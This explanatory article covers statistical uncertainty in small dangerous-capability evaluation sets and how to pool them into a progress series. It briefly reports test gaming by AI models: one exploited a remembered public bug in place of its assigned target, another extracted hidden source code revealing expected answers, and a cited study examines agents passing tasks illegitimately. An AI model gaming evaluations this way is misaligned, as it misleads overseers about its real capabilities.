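# Statistical uncertainty when small dangerous capability test results from different sources are pooled into one series

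## What goes into a series built from several small test sets

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. Most of these tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception and unconstrained autonomy. The AI model attempts a fixed collection of problems (a task set), a program or a human grader marks each attempt, and the organisation that ran the test publishes a score. Other benchmarks work the same way, but their scores serve a different purpose. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the purpose of dangerous capability testing is to find out how an AI model's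 performance changes a credible route to harm.

Developers act on the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections accordingly. Governments also want to know how fast capability is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the rate of cyber progress to help them prepare, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) is one published attempt to estimate that rate.

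Estimating a rate requires a series of scores from successive AI models, ordered by release date. Often no single source has enough tasks, or has tested enough models, to supply a good series, so analysts combine scores from several. A source here is an organisation, or one of its test programmes, that publishes scores using its own test set-up.

### Why the task sets are small

The table gives the sizes of some test sets that developers and outside testers used in 2026. The figures come from OpenAI's card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security firm that tested OpenAI's model.

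| Field | What the AI model has to do | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Carry out multi-stage attacks | 10 | Irregular |
| Cyber | Break software of the kind that isolates programs | 22 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | Exploit known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 41 | OpenAI |
| Biology | Plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish | 2 | Anthropic |
| Biology | Answer questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | OpenAI |
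| Biology | Find the error in a published protocol | 108 | OpenAI |
| AI research | Improve a small language model in five hours | 12 | OpenAI |
| AI research | Find real bugs in past OpenAI experiments | 41 | OpenAI |

Some sets are larger, such as ExploitGym, another cyber benchmark in OpenAI's card, which has 869 challenges. But the number of tasks drops quickly as they get longer, and the long tasks are often the ones that still separate strong AI models. AISI's main cyber suite has only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, had 31 tasks of that length out of 228 in January 2026. A set can also be less informative than its size suggests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the 41 Chrome bugs, so that set can no longer show whether a later AI model is better.

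Much of the shortage comes from the expert labour needed to write and check questions. For the TroubleshootingBench test, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write out laboratory protocols they had used themselves and compose three questions about each, which produced 156 questions. Independent experts reviewed them, and 12 other experts sat the test to provide a human baseline. Human timings are even scarcer. METR had measured how long people take on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

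The tests also take computing time to run. In one biology task, Anthropic's AI models predict which modified virus shells will assemble correctly. A run may last 24 hours on a graphics processor, and Anthropic makes eight runs under each of five conditions, so one AI model can use 960 processor-hours on what is arguably a single task.

Secrecy also keeps the sets small, because outsiders can't add to a set they can't see. All but one of the 22 flaws in OpenAI's isolation-software test were previously unknown, and OpenAI is withholding the product names while it reports the flaws to the people responsible. But published tasks may end up in training data. On one of the Chrome tasks, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled a different, publicly documented one, and got in through that instead.

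### Why analysts combine sources

A test set stops being useful for tracking progress once AI models can solve nearly all of it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 problems from four hacking competitions, which contributed 17, 12, 9 and 2. The best of the eight models tested in the paper solved seven problems, or 17.5%. Less than two years later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the problems Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card. Because Anthropic left out five problems, even this shared public set changed slightly between the two results. OpenAI has also retired two of its older cyber tests because its models were close to the maximum score. A series that runs longer than one set stays useful therefore has to join results from different sets.

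Pooling also adds more tasks, which in principle reduces chance error. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results on many benchmarks, most of which do not test dangerous capabilities, into one number per AI model. Anthropic uses the line through those numbers to judge whether progress has sped up. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.46 for Claude Mythos 5. The 95% confidence interval around each score is more than nine points wide.

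### The measures, and what makes them vary

The simplest score is the success rate, the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. With many tasks, an analyst can calculate the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this approximation becomes unreliable in small sets.

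Comparisons between AI models work better in log-odds than in percentages. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. An AI model that solves three tasks and fails nine has log-odds of ln(3/9), or −1.10, and one that solves exactly half has log-odds of zero. Percentages bunch together near 0 and 100, and log-odds spread them out. A gain of 1 in log-odds lifts an AI model from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%. A step is the change in log-odds from one AI model to the next on the same task set.

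Each point on the chart reflects several kinds of variation besides the AI model's ability. An AI model's output is partly random, so repeated runs at one task can differ. In AISI's tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six attempts out of ten. Tasks also differ in difficulty. In the results collected on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page, the average credit across eight AI models ranged from 0% on one problem to 69% on another. Some tasks are related, so their results tend to rise and fall together. For example, the 262 files in OpenAI's reverse-engineering test all derive from 19 programs. Sources differ in their tools and limits, and METR found that two of five AI models scored higher on the same tasks under its old test software than under its new one. Sources also report results differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation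 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers, one of which counted the best of 12 attempts in hacking tests, often a single attempt in tests of AI self-improvement, and the consensus of 32 answers in biology questions.

### Two questions behind one score

Which of these layers matter depends on whether the reader wants to know how well an AI model does on these exact tasks or how well it would do across the wider population of similar tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy." People routinely publish one percentage without saying which they mean.

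The estimate is often much the same whether it describes accuracy on the test set itself or on all tasks of that kind, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose an AI model always solves the same three tasks in a set of twelve and always fails the other nine. Its benchmark accuracy is 25%, and rerunning the test always gives the same result, so the interval has zero width. Now suppose the model can solve a quarter of all the tasks of this kind that anyone might write. For the same model, a new random draw of twelve tasks would contain exactly three solvable ones only about 26% of the time. About one draw in six would contain five or more, and about one in six would contain one or none.

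Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) splits an AI model's score on a question into the average it would reach over endless repetitions and the random departure from that average in a given run. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from that departure, but generalized accuracy is also subject to chance in which questions were selected. This added source of variation is independent, so it can only widen the interval. When NIST compared 22 AI models on a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

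GPT-6 Astra broke ten of OpenAI's 22 isolation-software targets, or 45%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. Astra's rate is accurate for those 22 targets, but it depends on how many of each type OpenAI included. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs), five of the fourteen file parsers and one of the three network proxies. If OpenAI had included fourteen runtimes and five parsers, the same success rate within each category would have given about 14 out of 22, or 64%.

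A forecast is almost always about generalized accuracy, because the concern is the software that attackers will face next year, which no tester has put in a set, rather than those 22 targets themselves. The wider interval is therefore the right one for a series used to estimate a rate of progress. METR builds its intervals this way, by resampling task families, tasks and runs, so that they reflect the results an entirely new set of tasks might have given.

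Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the tasks were drawn at random. People usually choose tasks by hand, for reasons that shift over time, and no formula for sampling error covers the resulting changes in difficulty. For example, after METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, it judged that the new ones probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

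### An invented series

A small invented data set shows how these problems combine. Developers release four AI models, A, B, C and D, six months apart. Source X has 12 tasks and tests A, B and C. Source Y has 40 tasks and tests B, C and D. Source Z has 8 tasks and tests only C and D. It counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, 12 tasks | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) | 7 (58%) | not tested |
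| Y, 40 tasks | not tested | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) | 22 (55%) |
| Z, 8 tasks, any of five runs | not tested | not tested | 5 (63%) | 7 (88%) |
| Average of X and Y | 25% | 33% | 49% | 55% |
| Average of X, Y and Z | 25% | 33% | 54% | 71% |

Z's generous rule resembles one used in practice. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage attacks, while the model's average success rate was 59%.

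An analyst in a hurry might average whatever percentages are available for each AI model. With only test sets X and Y, the average gains 8 points, then 16, then 6, so progress seems to speed up and then stall. When Z is included, the gains before rounding are about 8, 20 and 18 points, and progress seems to speed up and stay fast.

Both stories result from differences in which models each source tested. X is the easier set, or has the more helpful set-up, since B and C each score about 17 or 18 points higher there than in Y. A's average contains only the easy set, while B's also includes the hard one, which hides half of B's improvement over A. D's average leaves out the easy set, which hides most of D's improvement over C. B and C are the only AI models with scores from both X and Y, so the average of X and Y shows the gain at its proper size only from B to C. The scores from Z then raise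 the end of the series, and raise D more than C, because Z makes up half of D's average and a third of C's.

Comparing AI models within a task set avoids the shifting mix, since both models faced the same problems. In X, each new model scores 17 percentage points higher than the last, and in Y, 15 points higher. In log-odds, every step is between 0.6 and 0.8: A to B is 0.76 in X, B to C is 0.67 in X and 0.69 in Y, and C to D is 0.61 in Y. There are too few tasks to prove that progress was steady, but the results in X and Y show no sign of a surge or a stall.

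Z looks like the exception, with a step of 1.44 from C to D. This is partly because its scoring rule puts it on a different scale from the other two sources, and partly because it has only eight tasks. If D had solved six of them instead of seven, its step in Z would have been 0.59, slightly smaller than the step in Y.

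## How uncertain a score is when there are few tasks

Suppose an AI model can solve a share θ of all the tasks of some kind that anyone might write. A tester picks n of them at random and makes one run at each. The tasks may vary a lot in difficulty, but each random pick still ends in success with probability θ. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a single result has a variance (average squared distance from its mean) of θ(1 − θ). Variances of independent results add, so the number of successes has variance nθ(1 − θ). Turning that number into a success rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

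standard error = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

Because θ is unknown, the usual method uses the observed success rate instead. It then extends the 95% interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of that rate, assuming that chance errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve. In the invented data, AI model A solved 3 of source X's 12 tasks. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 12), or 12.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.5% to 49.5%.

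This interval is for generalized accuracy, and NIST found it too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is much too narrow if the tasks are related. Qiu (2026) drew 100 maths problems from only ten templates in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, and intervals labelled 95% contained the true score 51% of the time.

Small task sets make the interval unreliable even when the tasks are independent. If A had solved all 12 tasks, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. An AI model with a true success rate of 90% solves all 12 about 28% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Overall, the "95%" interval for this model contains the true rate only 71% of the time. The interval can also include impossible values, such as an upper limit of 107% for a score of 11 out of 12.

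### Three intervals that work better

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses a separate standard error for each possible true rate, calculated as if that rate were correct. The interval includes every rate for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For a score of 3 of 12, a true rate of 53% implies a standard error of 14.4 points. The observed 25% is 28 points away, almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, so 53% is the upper limit. A true rate of 9% implies a standard error of 8.2 points, and 25% is again about 1.96 standard errors away, so 9% is the lower limit.

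There is no need to try candidates one by one. The limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation, (p − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n, where p is the observed rate and z is 1.96. With k successes, they are:

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The middle of this interval is 31% rather than 25% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass tasks without legitimately solving them, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero.

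The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. For a score of 3 out of 12, the lower limit is the true rate at which a score of 3 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the true rate at which a score of 3 or fewer would have that probability. The interval is 5% to 57%.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. A beta distribution, which covers rates between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b, is a convenient prior because the updated distribution is also a beta. After k successes in n tasks, its parameters are a + k and b + n − k. The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. With this prior, 3 successes in 12 tasks give updated parameters of 4 and 10, and cutting off 2.5% of the probability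 at each end leaves a credible interval of 9% to 54%. Given the prior and the data, the true rate lies inside this interval with a probability of 95%.

| Method | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 | How often it contains a true rate of 90%, with 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.5% to 49.5% | 100% to 100% | 71% |
| Wilson | 9% to 53% | 76% to 100% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5% to 57% | 74% to 100% | 99.6% |
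| Bayesian, uniform prior | 9% to 54% | 75% to 99.8% | 97% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is usually too wide. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at every possible true rate, and because the number of successes must be a whole number, its coverage exceeds 95% at most rates. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average but can be too narrow when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. With 12 tasks and a true rate of 99%, both contain the true rate only 89% of the time. The Bayesian interval in the table also leaves out 100% even after a perfect score, because it always excludes the highest rates. An analyst can avoid this by using the most plausible rates that together hold 95% of the probability, which gives an interval of 79% to 100%.

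### Perfect and zero scores

For a perfect score the exact calculation is short. An AI model with true rate θ solves all n tasks with probability θ to the power n. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.025 to the power 1/n. That is 54% for 6 of 6 and 74% for 12 of 12. (Someone who only wants a lower bound, with the whole 5% risk on that side, can use 0.05 instead, and gets 61% and 78%.)

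Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every run. If those six were a random sample of all cyber tasks of that length, the model's success rate across all such tasks could still be as low as 54%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on 41 Chrome bugs is stronger evidence, with a lower limit of 91%. A tester would need 72 successes with no failures to show a rate of at least 95%.

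A score of zero is uncertain in the same way, and it often matters more in dangerous capability testing because it may reassure people. The upper limit for 0 of 12 is 26%. An AI model that can carry out a quarter of the attacks in some category would still fail all 12 tasks about 3% of the time. The upper limit for 0 of 6 is 46%.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the intervals on simulated results, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate (its coverage) at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Coverage varied very little across five repetitions with different random seeds.

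The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every test size, reaching only 92.5% even with 100 questions. A direct calculation for the same set-up gives about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. Most of the shortfall with three questions comes from zero and perfect scores, which produce intervals with no width. When true rates are spread evenly, every possible score is equally likely, so half of all three-question tests end in 0 or 3.

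Bootstrap intervals did badly too. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between them. If all twelve results are successes, every new sample is also twelve successes, so this interval also has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated coverage at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

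Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score. They accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, as in benchmarks with thousands of questions. They choose not to give a sample size above which it is safe, because that size depends on the case and the better methods are about as easy to use.

The simulation favours the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, so its average coverage was bound to be correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. With few questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess shrank quickly as questions were added.

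*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a larger set of simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items. It also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and advises against the bootstrap. But Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, partly because false alarms are hardest to control there without losing the ability to detect real differences. Under that rule, sources X and Z, with 12 and 8 tasks, would get no intervals. That seems too strict for a series, where the alternative is usually a percentage with no interval.

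### The gap between two scores

A series is used to compare scores, and people commonly judge whether two scores differ by checking whether their error bars overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends declaring no winner while the intervals overlap. Arawjo writes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question", and the arithmetic shows that this is correct.

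Chance errors in two independent scores partly cancel, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is always less than the sum of the two standard errors. If both scores have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 times that size is significant at the 5% level, but the two 95% intervals don't separate until the gap is 3.9 times that size. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore lowers the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6% and misses many real differences. Hariri and colleagues give the correct formula for a gap in the same paper.

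In source Y, B solved 10 of the 40 tasks and D solved 22. Their Wilson intervals, 14.2% to 40.2% and 39.8% to 69.3%, overlap slightly. But the standard errors of the two scores, 6.8 and 7.9 points, combine to a standard error of 10.4 points for the difference. The 30-point gap therefore has an interval of roughly 10 to 50 points, so D is clearly better than B on tasks like these.

In 1998, the statistician Robert Newcombe proposed an interval for small sets that combines the Wilson limits of the two scores in a similar way. It puts the gap between B and D at 9 to 48 points. A standard small-sample correction replaces 1.96 with the larger multipliers of the t-distribution, but it is not an adequate alternative. Bowyer and colleagues found that it made intervals for a gap more than 100 points wide in the smallest sets.

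The standard error of a step on the log-odds scale is the square root of 1/successes + 1/failures, summed over the two AI models being compared. The step from A to B in source X is 0.76, with an interval from −0.98 to 2.50. The step from B to C in source Y is 0.69, with an interval from −0.26 to 1.65. None of the five steps in the invented data is distinguishable from zero on its own.

This formula can't be used with a perfect score because it divides by the number of failures, which is then zero. Exact methods don't always solve this problem. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the exact interval for the odds ratio (before taking logarithms) was infinitely wide in 17% of comparisons with ten questions and 6.5% of those with 30. They recommend Bayesian intervals here as well.

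In AISI's published results for The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, GPT-5.5 completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Because all the runs are at one task, any interval describes success on this particular network and not cyber ability in general. Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of −12 to +60 percentage points for the difference. If both AI models had the same success rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways nine successes could be divided among the 20 runs. With uniform priors, the probability that Mythos Preview has the higher rate is 90%.

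The ordering is therefore likely but far from settled. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts, so the same numbers apply to the improvement between versions. If the true completion rates are 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each AI model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

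### What pairing by task gains

When two AI models attempt the same tasks, part of the chance error is common to both. An unusually hard draw of tasks lowers both scores and leaves the gap much as it was. To use this, an analyst needs the results task by task. The tasks that both AI models solved, or both failed, say nothing about which is better. What matters is how many the newer one gained and how many it lost. The gap is (gained − lost)/n, and its standard error is:

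√(gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n) / n

In source Y, B solved 10 tasks and C solved 16. C may have solved all the tasks that B did and six others. Or it may have solved 12 tasks that B failed and failed six that B solved, which is what one would expect if the two AI models' successes were unrelated. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.6 percentage points in the first case. In the second it is 10.3 points, the same as without pairing.

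The exact version of McNemar's test treats each item that only one of two systems gets right as a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare two systems word by word. Six gains and no losses give a two-sided p-value of 0.03, while twelve gains and six losses give 0.24, even though the net gain is six in both cases. If a source publishes only totals, outsiders cannot tell whether its data show progress and must use the wider unpaired interval.

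Pairing results by item still leaves a lot of uncertainty when very few items change outcome. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a change of prompt raised the number of flawed items that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 of 20 to 18 of 20. The model rejected four items it had missed before and missed one it had rejected. The p-value is 0.38, and the interval for the difference runs from −7 to +37 percentage points.

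Researchers disagree on the best interval for paired results. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both did badly in small paired sets, while a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two AI models did well. Arawjo later found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, and that an older formula by Bonett and Price, which Bowyer and colleagues had not tried, has better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms. The Bonett-Price formula adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss before calculating the interval in the usual way. For B and C in source Y, it gives 2 to 27 points if C lost no tasks and −6 to 35 points if C lost six. It is also simple enough to work out by hand, which makes it the better default for sets of this size.

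A series of four AI models contains six possible pairs. If each comparison has a 5% false alarm rate and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Comparisons on shared tasks are not independent, so the true figure differs, but more comparisons still make a false alarm more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired calculation to any number of AI models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. Even with that many questions, the claims that one model ranked above another were supported only after the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

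## Variation between repeated runs of the same AI model

An AI model can fail a task in one run and solve it in another, even if neither the model nor the task has changed. This happens mainly because of sampling. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a long cyberattack, a small early difference, such as which machine to scan first, can lead one run to succeed and another to fail.

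Testers can make the software always pick the most probable token, but runs may still differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers slightly changes the total. That order can depend on how many other requests the processor is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these rounding differences can change which one the software picks.

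The test environment can also change between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent answer questions using live web searches, and search results change over time. Grading adds more variation. If a language model marks the answers, it has sampling noise of its own, so the success rate depends on both the AI model being tested and the grader. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task the AI model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and whether such a run counts as a success depends on the rule for cheating.

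Repeated runs show only the effects of things that change between them. If a tester uses the same faulty tool or mistaken grading rule in every run, the results may be identical and all wrong.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose an AI model's chance of success, q, differs from task to task, so that it might be 95% on one and 2% on another. The result of a single run at a task has variance q(1 − q), and the average of this over all tasks of the same kind is the within-task variance. The variance of q across those tasks is the between-task variance.

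Now draw one task at random and make K runs at it. The average result differs from the overall success rate θ for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average, which contributes the between-task variance. The K runs may also have been lucky or unlucky for that task, which contributes the within-task variance divided by K. These two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides the total by n:

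variance of the mean score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × K)

The standard error is the square root of this. The two variances always add up to θ(1 − θ), so with K = 1 the formula reduces to the one for a single run per task. An interval based on one run per task therefore already includes run noise and needs no further widening.

In the invented data, AI model C solved 16 of source Y's 40 tasks, or 40%, which gives a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose that 0.16 of this lies between tasks and 0.08 within them. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.24/40), or 7.7 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce the within-task part to 0.008 and the standard error to 6.5 points. With unlimited runs it would still be 6.3 points, because repeated runs don't reduce the between-task part. Source Y could get the same 6.3 points by adding 20 tasks and running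 all 60 once.

The table shows what the same 400 runs would achieve if source Y spread them over different numbers of tasks.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 40 | 12.7 points |

All of this applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, only the within-task variance contributes, so the standard error is 4.5 points with one run per task and 1.4 points with ten, and it does approach zero as more runs are added.

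A tester needs at least two runs per task to separate within-task variance from between-task variance. If a model succeeds at a task with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the within-task variance can be estimated as half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. Here that share would be 16%, or about six of the 40 tasks. Source X has 12 tasks and would be expected to produce only about two disagreements, so its estimate would be very rough.

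### When extra runs are worth making

Repeated runs help much more when estimating the gap between two AI models on the same tasks than when estimating one model's score. Pairing the results by task cancels much of the between-task variance, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Suppose AI model B also has a within-task variance of 0.08, and that C's improvement over B varies little from task to task, with a variance of 0.02. With one run each, the variance of the gap is (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.08)/40, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points. The paired formula gives about the same standard error if C gained seven tasks and lost one. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 3.0 points, and the interval around the 15-point gap narrows from 2–28 points to 9–21 points.

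The benefit of more runs depends on the assumed 0.02. If C is much better than B at some types of task and worse at others, the variance of the improvement is larger, so more runs help less.

Cost is the other reason to repeat tasks, since a run is often much cheaper than a new task. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a single score is:

K = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (within-task variance / between-task variance))

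With the variances above, a source should run each task five times if a new task costs as much as 50 runs, and ten times if it costs as much as 200. Long agentic tasks can call for fewer runs per task because each run is also expensive.

### Runs of one task are not separate tasks

A source that makes ten runs at each of 40 tasks has 400 results. The correct standard error of its success rate is 6.5 points, but putting n = 400 into the standard error formula gives 2.4. A "95%" interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true success rate only about 54% of the time.

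The mistake is to treat the runs as independent draws from all tasks. If an AI model solves a task once, it will probably solve it again, so a second run adds less information than a new task would. The correlation ρ between two runs at the same task is the between-task share of the total variance, which in the example is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. K runs at one task are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent results. With this correlation, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent results, and adding more runs cannot raise that number above 1.5.

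Real test results show strong agreement between runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. As a baseline, they used a curve for each AI model that predicts its chance of success from how long the task takes a person. If those chances were right and all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

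Human working time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI model. If the curve gives a model a 50% chance on each of two tasks that take a person an hour, the model may still solve one every time and never solve the other. If the true chance were 50% on each, six runs at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. The gap between 60% and 83% therefore depends partly on the baseline, and a curve that also used each task's own difficulty would have predicted more agreement. Nguyen and Fithian point out that wrongly assuming independence does not necessarily make the curves wrong. It does make any interval calculated as though each run were new evidence unreliable.

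If every task has the same number of runs, the analyst can calculate the standard error by averaging the runs at each task, treating those n averages as the data, and dividing their standard deviation by √n. AISI uses resampling for its time horizon estimates (the length of task an AI model completes with a given reliability). It builds 1,000 artificial data sets by redrawing both tasks and runs, which keeps the runs of a task together. Two-stage resampling counts run noise almost twice, but the effect is small with ten runs, giving 6.6 points instead of 6.5 in the example.

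### The beta-binomial distribution

Averaging works less well when some tasks have two runs and others twenty, or when the analyst wants to fit a curve to all the results. The usual remedy is the beta-binomial distribution. The ordinary binomial distribution describes the number of successes in K runs that all have the same chance of success. The beta-binomial lets that chance, q, vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, the same family used earlier as a prior for single scores. Within a task, each run succeeds independently with chance q.

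Its two settings are the overall success rate θ and the correlation ρ. In the notation of the beta distribution:

a = θ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The number of successes in K runs has variance Kθ(1 − θ) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary binomial variance. As ρ approaches 1, the runs in nearly every set either all succeed or all fail.

For AI model C, with θ = 0.4 and ρ = 2/3, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3. This beta distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the model would almost always fail or almost always succeed on most tasks. Over ten runs, the beta-binomial gives a 37% chance of no successes and a 19% chance of ten, so all ten runs would have the same result in 57% of sets. Under a binomial with a 40% chance of success on every run, that would happen in only 0.6% of sets.

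An analyst estimates θ and ρ together by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. Tasks with many runs then get less weight per run. Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial inside a statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each task, so their ρ measures only the agreement between runs that difficulty and the AI model's general ability don't explain. A value of ρ from one analysis therefore can't simply be reused in another.

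### Choosing which tasks to repeat

If most tasks give the same result on every run, giving every task the same number of runs wastes many of them, because a tenth success after nine others changes the estimated success rate very little. Kher and colleagues developed a method for choosing, after each run, which task to repeat next.

One method estimates how many tasks an AI model solves with a probability above some threshold. It gives each task a separate beta distribution for its chance of success and updates that distribution after every run of the task. The next run goes to the task where it should reduce the uncertainty of the count the most. Suppose the threshold is 50% and each task starts with a uniform prior. A task with one success in two runs then has a 50% chance of being above the threshold, while a task with two successes in two runs has an 87.5% chance. One more run would be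 expected to reduce the variance of the count by 0.035 for the first task and 0.012 for the second, so the first task gets the run.

Kher and colleagues tested this method on four benchmarks. On 15 simulated household tasks and 27 web-search questions, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than spreading them evenly. On 80 comparisons between the answers of two AI models, it saved more than half of the runs. It gained little on 100 harmful requests, because the AI model behaved the same way on nearly all of them, leaving few uncertain cases on which to concentrate runs.

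For dangerous capability tests, where one run may take a day, savings of this size matter. But the method treats the task set as fixed, so it reduces uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark but not the uncertainty due to variation between tasks. It also runs some tasks far more often than others, so pooling all the runs can be misleading. If an AI model succeeds in two of two runs at one task and nine of eighteen at another, the pooled rate is 55%, while the average over the two tasks is 75%. Many standard intervals also assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Kher and colleagues avoid that problem because their Bayesian updating remains valid when earlier results determine which task is run next.

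### Many runs at a single task

AISI's cyber ranges are an extreme case of relying on repeated runs, because each range is a whole simulated network, so expensive to build that it is effectively a task set of size one. In the range called The Last Ones, the AI model must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten, a difference that chance could easily produce.

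With a completion rate of 30%, the number of attempts also determines whether anyone notices the capability. One attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three would all fail 34% of the time. Ten would all fail about 3% of the time. A source that makes one attempt and reports a failure has therefore ruled out very little. (Counting the best of several attempts avoids this problem, but it produces a different kind of score.)

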